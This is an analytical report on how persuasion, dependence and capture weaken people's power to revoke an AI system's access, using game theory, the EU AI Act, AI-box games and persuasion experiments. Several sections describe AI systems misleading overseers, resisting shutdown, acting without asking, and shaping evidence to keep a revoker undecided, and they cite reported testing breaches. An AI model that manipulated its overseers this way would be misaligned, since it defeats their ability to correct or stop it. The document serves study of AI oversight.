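# Persuasion and Capture of the People Who Can Revoke an AI System's Access

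## Revocable access and the people who can withdraw it

Revocable access is the use of money, computing, data, tools or authority that someone else can withdraw. Almost everything an AI system uses today is revocable in this way. A model runs on servers that a company owns or rents, reaches the internet through accounts that people opened, and spends money only because somebody connected it to a card. This matters more now that developers sell agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves and can send messages, run software or buy things as part of those tasks.

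One argument for calm about AI is that a system that owns nothing can act only with what people lend it, so it can do harm only until they take it back. Policymakers tend to meet a shorter version of this argument. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a visit to Britain's foreign ministry to talk about AI, where one of the officials' key questions was "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) describes much the same question as a common rebuke to fears about AI.

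The argument is strong, since a card with a £500 limit caps the loss at £500, however capable the software that uses it. But it depends on the premise, usually unstated, that the people who can withdraw access will do so when they should. The objection is that the argument only moves the problem from the switch to the person holding it. As Hastings-Woodhouse writes, "AIs may simply convince their human overseers not to turn them off". People also keep a system on because they are fond of it, or because their work would stop without it.

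*Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off: speed, dangers that nobody notices, the lack of a single point of failure, other people's reliance on it, means of defence, and the ability to copy itself and spread. Copying and spreading make the switch ineffective, since access can't in practice be revoked from a system with copies on a thousand strangers' machines. Reliance leaves the switch working but gives someone a reason not to use it. The essay identifies reliance as the likely source of the most immediate trouble, and suggests that emotional dependence may put as much pressure on people as economic dependence. It also raises the question of who the "we" in "can we unplug it" is, but leaves most of that question open.

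### A plumbing firm and its agent

Suppose the owner of a plumbing firm with twelve employees gives an AI agent the company card, an e-mail account and the logins for her parts suppliers. The agent orders boilers and fittings, pays the invoices and sends her a summary every Friday. She is a revoker, a person or body with both the authority and the practical means to withdraw an AI system's access. Her brother, who owns half the firm, is not a revoker because he has the authority to stop the agent but does not know which accounts it uses. The apprentice, who knows all the passwords but has no right to change them, is not one either.

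Persuasion is communication that changes a person's belief or behaviour, by good reasons or bad. If the Friday summary correctly shows that the agent saved £4,000 last quarter, and the owner keeps the agent on for that reason, the summary has persuaded her and nothing has gone wrong. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or bypassing their reasoning. The same summary would manipulate her if it reached £4,000 by leaving out two duplicate payments, whatever the agent intended.

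Two slower influences, dependence and capture, don't require any particular message. Dependence is reliance on a system's work or judgement that makes doing without it difficult or hard to imagine. For example, a business may depend on an agent to order parts because the clerk who used to do it left in the spring and nobody else knows the suppliers. Capture is a steady shift in an overseer's decisions toward the interests of the party overseen. This could happen if the IT consultant the owner pays to monitor the agent also earns commission from the company that sells it. If he takes no commission but learns everything he knows about the agent from the seller's reports, the problem is information capture, which occurs because the overseer relies on the overseen party for evidence.

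Some of this influence comes from the AI system, through the agent's own messages. Some comes from its maker, as when the seller's account manager rings to offer three free months, and some from its users, such as the fitters who tell the owner they would hate to lose the agent. These sources are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies, since retraining the model would not change what the account manager does.

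### The five steps of a revocation

To unplug an AI system, its owner has to do five things: notice a problem, judge it, decide what to do, carry out the decision and hold to it.

In March the agent pays an invoice twice, and somebody has to notice. If the owner sees only the Friday summary, all her evidence about the agent comes from the agent itself, so information capture can keep her from noticing the error. Dependence can also make errors harder to notice, though more slowly, because once nobody at the firm orders parts, nobody there would recognize an odd price.

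Once she has seen the double payment, she has to judge whether it was a slip or part of a pattern. She will probably ask the agent. Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with and praise its user more than the facts support) have most of their effect at this point. After months of hearing that her instructions were excellent, she may be more willing to accept the agent's explanation.

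Once the owner judges that the risk is real, she still has to decide whether to withdraw access. Her revocation threshold is the probability of harm above which she does so, and anything that makes withdrawal worse for her raises it. Dependence raises it because withdrawal would put her orders at risk. Attachment, an emotional bond with an AI system that makes its loss painful, raises the threshold for the user of a companion app. Capture can shift a regulator's or auditor's threshold over years of decisions that each looked reasonable.

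To carry out the decision, the owner has to cancel the card, change the passwords and tell the suppliers. Her dependence on the agent makes this harder, because if it opened half the supplier accounts, she may have no list of them. She then has to keep to her decision a week later, when deliveries are late, the fitters are complaining and the account manager is on the phone. OpenAI faced similar pressure on a much larger scale in August 2025, when it withdrew its GPT-4o model and gave it back to paying users within days of their protests.

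All five steps must succeed for access to end and stay ended. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At eight times in ten, the figure is 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, and real steps are not independent. A firm that relies heavily on its agent is likely to be weak at several steps at once, so the average firm may do somewhat better than this calculation suggests and the dependent firm much worse. Influence that makes a single step fail is enough to preserve access, even if the owner is not completely won over.

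### Who else can withdraw access

The owner can revoke the agent's access because she owns the accounts and has a contract with the seller. She can do this quickly and completely, but only for her own business, and the seller's other customers can keep using the agent. She is both the user and what lawyers call the deployer, the business that puts an AI system to work. In a larger company, different people have these roles. The clerk who uses the agent can close the window, while a manager holds the subscription and can end it for everyone in the building.

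Beyond the seller, the model's developer can also withdraw access. Its engineers have the most direct means, since they can block an account, roll back to an older version or stop serving a model, but their employer gives them the authority to do so and can remove it. Executives decide what to release and what to retire. The board can overrule or replace the executives under company law and the company's charter, but it has no direct control over the servers and learns about the model largely from the people it supervises. Some developers have also promised in advance to stop under certain conditions. In December 2024 Hastings-Woodhouse cited voluntary industry commitments to build "kill switches", and an Anthropic policy that vowed to halt training, or even delete a model, if the company could not meet particular safety standards. Companies make these commitments themselves and can revise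 them.

If an AI developer rents its computers from a cloud host, the host physically controls the machines and can suspend the developer for breaking its terms or not paying. Suspension cuts off every user of the model at once. The host also has financial reasons to avoid it, because a large AI developer is a major customer and some hosts own shares in the developers they serve.

Regulators get their power from statute, and it can reach a model throughout a market or beyond it. Washington's use of export controls in June 2026, reported in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), reached beyond the US market. Courts can order a company to stop, and they can overturn a regulator's order, but only when somebody brings a case. In the EU, courts can be involved both before and after a revocation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*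 (2026), an amendment to the bloc's AI law, inspectors may need a national judge's permission to enter a company's premises, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the resulting fine.

The further out a revoker is on this map, the more they can cut off and the less they know. The plumber sees the double payment and can stop one agent. Officials in Brussels can take a model off a market of some 450 million people, but they will hear of her double payment only if somebody reports it. Having more revokers doesn't increase protection proportionally, because each can assume another is better placed to act.

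### What the EU AI Act provides

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out some of these powers in unusual detail. It treats high-risk AI systems separately from general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots and agents run on. The high-risk category covers listed uses such as recruitment, as well as the safety parts of certain regulated products.

For high-risk systems the central provision is Article 14, on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

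- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override what it produced;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

This list nearly matches the plumber's sequence. Monitoring helps an overseer notice, awareness and interpretation help them judge, the right to disregard the system lets them decide, and the button lets them carry out the decision. Nothing on the list helps them stick to the decision a week later. The European Commission's *Article 26* comes nearest, since it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and "the necessary support".

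Article 14 requires that it be possible to stop a system, but it does not oblige anyone to do so. That duty falls on deployers, who must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities where use may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. An explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for constraints that the system cannot override and mechanisms that guide the overseer on whether, when and how to intervene. The provider identifies these measures before the system goes on sale. This is sensible because the provider knows the system best, but it also means that the provider writes much of the guidance for the people who oversee its system.

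None of these duties applies yet. The amending regulation of July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duties would not cover the plumber's agent, because ordering boilers is not a listed use, but they would if she had it sift job applications.

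The European Commission already has the power to seek the withdrawal of general-purpose models. According to its *Article 93* page, the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, "request" a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission cannot withdraw the model itself, so the provider has to do it. If a provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine for a company like Alphabet at more than €9 billion.

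Article 93 also lets the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed.

Two newer instruments give regulators stronger powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, which is well short of a full case. The amending regulation gives the AI Office sole charge of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, with some exceptions such as systems for border control. The Office can order corrective action on the systems it oversees and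 impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

### What happens when nobody acts

If the plumber does nothing on Friday, the card still works on Monday. She may have missed the double payment, noticed it but been unable to decide what to do, or decided to end the agent's access but been too busy to ring the bank. Because access continues until somebody ends it, each of these has the same effect as a considered decision to keep the agent on. Anyone who wants access to continue therefore only needs her to stay unsure, and does not have to convince her that the agent is safe.

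Regulators work under the same default. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a spokesman, asked about the OpenAI incidents, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic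 requests for information about the breaches. As of 6 December it had "only sent requests for information", and formal investigations might open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Those months do not prove that anyone had influenced the Commission, because more ordinary explanations could account for them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, while a study that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The law is also unsettled. The Act exempts research, both breaches happened during testing, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) found lawyers contesting whether the Act covers them. The European Commission had also said beforehand that it regards dialogue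 with providers as "a first tool of choice". But the default applies whether the reasons for waiting are good or bad, so thin staffing, honest legal doubt and successful lobbying would all have left the models where they were.

There are decent reasons for letting access continue until someone withdraws it. Most double payments are slips, and an owner who cancelled the card after each one would soon be unable to buy parts. A regulator that could ban a product on suspicion would sometimes make mistakes and sometimes abuse the power. The interim measures in the July regulation are a compromise. They let the Commission act on less evidence, but someone there still has to decide to act. The plumber could more simply ask her bank for a card that expires every month unless she renews it. If she had doubts or delayed, the agent would then lose its access. The pressure on her would be to renew, and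 after a year without problems she might well do so without checking.

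## What the power to switch off is worth when the system shapes the evidence

Game theory can compare a good revoker with a poor one, and with none at all, to quantify how much the plumber's power to cancel the card protects her. The usual starting point is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models when a machine would have reason not to disable its own off switch.

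### The off-switch game

The game has a human, a robot, and one proposed action. The robot moves first. It can take the action immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or tell the human what it proposes and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.

Both players get U, the action's value to the human, if the action goes ahead, and zero if the robot ends up switched off. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is therefore to serve the human, but it is unsure how.

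A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so a robot that waits for the human's decision gets all the possible gains and none of the losses. If it acted at once, its expected payoff would be the average of U, losses included, and if it switched itself off, it would get zero. Waiting is never worse than either, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the robot learns the sign of U from the human's decision.

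Suppose the plumber's agent proposes to move all her orders to a new supplier. The move would gain her £10,000 with probability 0.6 and lose her £20,000 with probability 0.4. The agent can't tell whether it would gain or lose money, but she can, because she has dealt with this supplier before. In thousands of pounds, acting without asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking her first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the move whenever it would lose money.

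The result holds only if the robot is uncertain about U. If it already knew U, it would learn nothing by asking, and it would lose something whenever the human might decide wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. More uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to ask, but designers can't add as much as they like, because a robot with no idea what its user wants is not much use to her.

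The result also requires the human's decisions to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, asking her would be a lottery between acting and switching off, and the robot could do at least as well by picking the better option itself.

### What a revoker's mistakes cost

Suppose the plumber still approves every good proposal but mistakenly lets a harmful one through with probability m. Asking her is then worth 6 − 8m, because harmful proposals come up 40% of the time and each one she approves loses her 20. The value is 4 at m = 0.25 and 2 at m = 0.5. It reaches zero at m = 0.75, where she would do just as well if she had never given the agent the card. At m = 1 it is −2, the same as having no switch, even though the switch still works.

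The plumber could also block good proposals. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a human who may choose wrongly in either direction. If the plumber blocks a good proposal with probability k, this approach gives a value of 6(1 − k) − 8m. If she tossed a coin each time, k and m would both be 0.5 and the value would be −1, so she would be better off without the agent.

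The kind of mistakes the plumber makes matters as well as the number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a "noisily rational" human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. In their formula she allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more noise. With U in thousands of pounds and β = 10, she would let the £20,000 loss through about 12% of the time and block the £10,000 gain about 27% of the time, and asking her would still be worth about £3,400. This assumption is forgiving, because somebody who wants the agent to stay has most reason to influence her when she would otherwise stop it, which is when the action is harmful.

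Influence also weakens the robot's reason to ask. When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when it gets slightly better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she approves everything, π′ is zero and the incentive disappears. So a revoker who no longer responds to the facts misses harmful proposals, and even a well-meaning robot gains nothing by bringing them to her.

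Other writers doubt that uncertainty produces deference as reliably as the theorem suggests. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain that deferring would teach it our actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another way to learn U might disable the switch, learn U, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws on a later result by Milli and others that a robot acting on a fallible human's underlying preferences can outperform one that follows her literal orders. All these objections concern whether the machine leaves the human in control of the switch. A company card avoids most of that problem because the bank is outside the agent's control, but the plumber still has to know when to call it.

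### When the human sees only part of the facts

In the original game the human knows everything that matters, whereas the plumber usually knows less about her own invoices than her agent does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that each player sees only some of the facts, but keeps the human rational and the payoffs shared.

In the main example, an AI assistant has code that would delete some files for its user. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the machine. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to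 refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. The best joint plan therefore has the assistant act without asking half the time, even though the assistant is helpful and the user is rational.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant can always defer to someone who knows everything it knows. But giving the human more information can sometimes make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks every time if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about only one of the two types of code. This gives her fewer chances to say no, even though it raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3.

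The same paper considers a human who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask her. Giving her more information can lower the payoff, so an assistant that chose what she sees could have an incentive to show her less, even though it shares her goals.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a case where that kind of human is dangerous. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. A fast grab from the top shelf now has an expected payoff of −840, compared with +430 on a sound shelf. The floor supervisor can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. By her estimate, the grab's expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would approve it if the robot asked. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the stack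 falls.

Nobody in this story has misled anyone. The supervisor's revocation threshold is 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%, and her estimate of 30% is just below that. If she understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, the question alone would raise her estimate above the threshold. Tong shows that she could learn this over repeated rounds, but the first stack will have fallen by then.

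### How evidence can sway a rational revoker

So far the robot and the human have wanted the same thing, but a system, or the company selling it, may want access to continue whether or not it should. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much such a party can influence someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the party is trying to do.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can't lie or hide results, but he chooses what to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask the expert. With no investigation, the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor's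 best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but it also points to guilt for three in seven innocent defendants. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent.

The same arithmetic applies to the plumber. After the double payment she thinks the agent is 70% likely to do serious harm, and she will switch it off if that probability is above 50%. The seller offers to run a diagnostic check and promises to send her the result, whatever it is. Among 100 firms in her position, 30 would have safe agents and 70 would have harmful ones. The seller designs a check that passes all 30 safe agents and 30 of the harmful ones. Half of the agents that pass are harmful, so their owners are at the threshold but not above it. All 60 owners keep their agents, whereas an honest and complete check would have left only 30 agents in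 place.

For the general formula, let h be the prior probability of harm and r the probability of harm above which the owner revokes access. Assume h is greater than r, so she would revoke access if she learned nothing more. Let x be the share of harmful agents that pass the check.

1. The seller should pass every safe agent, since failing one loses a customer and makes a pass no more convincing.
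2. The probability of a pass is then (1 − h) + hx, and the probability of harm given a pass is hx / [(1 − h) + hx].
3. The owner keeps the agent as long as this second figure is no higher than r. The seller gains by raising x until it equals r, which gives hx = r(1 − h)/(1 − r).
4. Putting that back into the probability of a pass gives (1 − h) + r(1 − h)/(1 − r), which simplifies to (1 − h)/(1 − r).

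No other way of presenting evidence gives access a higher chance of surviving. A rational person's beliefs after seeing evidence must average to her initial belief. If access survives with probability q, her average belief in harm is at most r when it survives and at most 1 when it doesn't. So h is at most qr + (1 − q), and rearranging gives the same limit on q.

With h at 70%, the formula gives these results:

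| Revocation threshold r | Access survives | Harmful agents that keep access |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 5% |
| 30% | 43% | 18% |
| 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 60% | 75% | 64% |
| 70% or more | 100% | 100% |

The system is safe 30% of the time in every row. A cautious revoker with a threshold of 10% lets through very few harmful agents, while one with a threshold of 60% lets through most of them. Anything that raises the threshold r, such as dependence on the agent, therefore also makes the revoker easier to persuade.

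The last row covers owners whose doubts are below their threshold, so they would keep the agent anyway. The seller does best by giving these owners no evidence. If an owner puts the chance of harm at 30% and her threshold is 50%, she is certain to keep the agent if she hears nothing, but a complete check would cut the chance that she keeps it to 70%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender gains nothing from persuasion when the receiver already does what the sender wants.

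In the supplier example, the owner stands to gain £10,000 or lose £20,000, so she should refuse when the chance of harm is above one third, and it is 40%. If she has never dealt with the supplier and relies on evidence designed by the agent's seller, then by the formula she approves 0.6/(2/3), or 90%, of such proposals, including 75% of the harmful ones. At that rate, m = 0.75, the value of asking her falls to zero. This happens even though she reasons correctly, because the seller's best evidence always leaves an approving owner indifferent between approving and refusing.

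She might gain something if she had several related questions to settle. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a person who must guess a list of yes-or-no facts, advised by an AI that tries to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. She scores no better than she would have from her prior beliefs when the facts are unrelated. When they are related, the advice can give her some useful information, but her score cannot exceed one and a half times what she would have got alone. In the best case the paper constructs, her score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 26%.

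### How well the assumptions hold

The seller in this model commits in advance to the design of the check and to reporting the result honestly. Without that commitment, the seller would report a pass every time, and the owner, knowing this, would ignore the report and cancel the card. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) describes the same outcome for the prosecutor, who is ignored by the judge if he can say whatever he likes. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no sender without commitment can do better than one who has it, so the percentages in the table are upper limits for a rational revoker.

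Kamenica and Gentzkow give real-world examples of commitment, including drug companies, which must register a trial's design before they collect any data, and rating agencies with fixed scoring procedures. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves that a sender who can't commit may still reach the full persuasion payoff in some equilibrium if the receiver has a suitable "punishing action". Withdrawing access may be such an action.

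*The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human ratings commits a language model to a fixed rule for what it tells people. The training rewards text that raters like, which tends to be text that makes them believe the model did as they asked, and the finished model applies the resulting habits to everyone. The comparison with deliberate persuasion holds for the fixed rule but is weaker on motive, since ratings measure approval in the moment and the raters were not trying to help the system keep its access.

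She would also have to know the rule. In the theory she knows that the check passes three in seven harmful agents, but in practice the seller is unlikely to tell her. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies receivers who must work out the rule from experience. Doing so is slow because the receiver has to learn how often each signal went with each true state. The plumber would need many summaries and some way to find out afterwards which were wrong.

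If the owner ignores how the seller chose the evidence, she does worse than the table suggests. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes "sophisticated" receivers, who account for how the information was selected, from "naive" ones, who don't. A naive owner who takes any pass at face value would keep every agent whose seller reports one, so the rational limit of 60% would not protect her. There is some reason to think that real audiences are partly naive. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist facing a rational politician does best to fund either a fully revealing study or none, yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. This pattern suggests that the audience may not be fully rational, although it would also make sense if lobbyists can't commit or have different payoffs from those in the example.

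The sender also needs to know the revoker's threshold, and *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) notes that a prosecutor may not know the judge's. The sender's uncertainty helps the revoker. Suppose the seller thinks the plumber's threshold is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. A check designed for 50% would fail to convince her half the time, so access would survive only 30% of the time. A check designed for the stricter 10% threshold would preserve access 33% of the time, so the seller does better to choose that one. If the plumber keeps her threshold private, she therefore gets evidence that meets the 10% standard even if she would have accepted 50%.

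The assumption that the system wants to keep its access is least certain when the sender is the AI itself. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even to their own detriment. So an agent could have a stake in the decision without always favouring continued access. The seller's motive is easier to establish, because the seller loses a subscription when she cancels. The formula doesn't depend on who designs the evidence, or on anyone having a plan. A seller that tried several styles of weekly summary and kept the one that lost the fewest customers could arrive at much the same rule.

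### One source the sender does not control

The seller's 60% also depends on controlling everything the plumber learns. Suppose the plumber pays a bookkeeper to audit a sample of invoices, and the audit is right 80% of the time, whether the agent is safe or harmful. The seller knows about the audit but not its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method also applies when receivers have their own information, and here it gives the following.

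If the seller's report leaves the plumber thinking harm is 20% likely or less, even a bad audit raises her estimate to no more than 50%, and she keeps the agent. If her estimate after the report is between 20% and 80%, she keeps the agent only when the audit is clean. Above 80%, she cancels whatever the audit shows. The seller's best plan is to bring her estimate down to 20% in one case out of six and leave it at 80% in the other five. At 80%, the audit comes back clean 32% of the time. She therefore keeps the agent with probability 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.32, or about 43%, down from 60%.

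The share of harmful agents that keep their access falls further, from 43% to 24%. The plumber now makes the right decision 80% of the time, up from 70%. She would do equally well if she read the audit and ignored the seller's report, so the whole improvement comes from the bookkeeper's audit. Even a poor audit helps. One that was right only 60% of the time would bring survival down to 50%, and one that was right 90% of the time would bring it down to about 39%.

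A second AI system might be a cheaper check than a bookkeeper. Yachbes and Tardos describe a model by Collina and colleagues in which several AI agents with different aims advise the same person. Competition between the agents can serve her almost as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would, if some weighted mix of their aims comes close to her own. Two agents that both aim only to keep the first one running don't meet that condition, because any mix of their aims is the same aim. A rival seller's agent might be more useful because it has a different bias.

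The calculation also assumes that the audit's errors are independent of the errors in the seller's check. If the bookkeeper works only from records that the agent has filed, the audit will miss any duplicate invoice that those records omit. If the audit only repeats what the seller's check found, it adds nothing, and the chance that access survives goes back up to 60%.

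## How far AI can change people's minds and decisions

The formula in the last section gives an upper limit on how far evidence can sway someone who reasons perfectly. Measuring how far real people can be swayed takes experiments, and until recently nobody had run large ones that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The best-known early test was a game between two humans, one of whom pretended to be the AI.

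### The AI-box games

One old proposal for controlling a machine much smarter than humans was to keep it in a "box", sealed hardware whose only link to the world is a text channel to its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that the machine would talk its makers into releasing it. When people told him that nothing anyone typed could change their minds, he offered to play the machine in a private chat, with the doubter as "gatekeeper", and to pay the doubter if he failed to persuade them.

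Yudkowsky played the AI-box game against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. They stood to gain $10 and $20 respectively by refusing to let him out, but both gave in. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped playing. The gatekeepers with more money at stake held out more often, but five games are too few to establish a pattern. The later players also seemed to him curious rather than sincerely convinced that they could not lose.

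Yudkowsky wrote down full rules after the second game. The gatekeeper must keep talking for an agreed minimum time, usually two hours, but may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. The AI player may lie but may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly lets the AI out. The gatekeeper decides alone. If she asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. If she tests something the AI has made, the AI player decides the result. Neither player may reveal what they said, because Yudkowsky didn't want outsiders to read one conversation and conclude that they would have resisted.

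Other people have played since, with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. In the comments he said that wins for the AI were "the exception rather than the norm", and that he knew of hardly any besides Yudkowsky's and his own. When asked later, the gatekeeper he beat no longer stood by the decision to let the AI out, after some thought. Datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, describes being certain of winning beforehand but giving in after about four hours.

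Readers of these accounts raised several objections. Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't rule out a side deal, or a gatekeeper who gave in to make people take AI risk more seriously, though in Tuxedage's case a third person read the log and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. Gatekeepers who win easily may not bother to write about it, so the published record may overstate how often the AI gets out. Every gatekeeper also knew that no dangerous machine was on the other end. Datawitch replied that the AI player has handicaps too, since they are only human and have only a few hours. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

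The rule that requires the gatekeeper to keep talking matters most for revocable access, because it prevents the simplest defence, which is to leave. Under the rules, the gatekeeper also has no time to reflect, advice from other people or independent tests, all of which a real overseer could have.

In another respect, the game is harder for the AI than real life would be. The AI player starts with no access and has to get a gatekeeper who firmly refuses to change their mind and release it. The plumber's agent already has the company card and keeps it until the plumber takes it away, so it only needs her to stay undecided. Walking away from the conversation is the gatekeeper's simplest defence, but it would not stop the agent from spending.

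### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. The team is based mainly at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

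In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The researchers measured each persuader's effect as the difference from that group, in percentage points (pp). The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to persuade by providing information.

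The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to world-champion debaters. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who entered a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues for every human group, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

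| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Selected laypeople (87) | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance. (The last row of the table compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment. By that method, the lead before coaching was 6.0 pp.)

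Even the best individual human persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who began opposed to a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version of the AI that had to write at the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 pp either way. The constrained AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion. Because the experiment changed length and speed together, it is unclear which mattered more.

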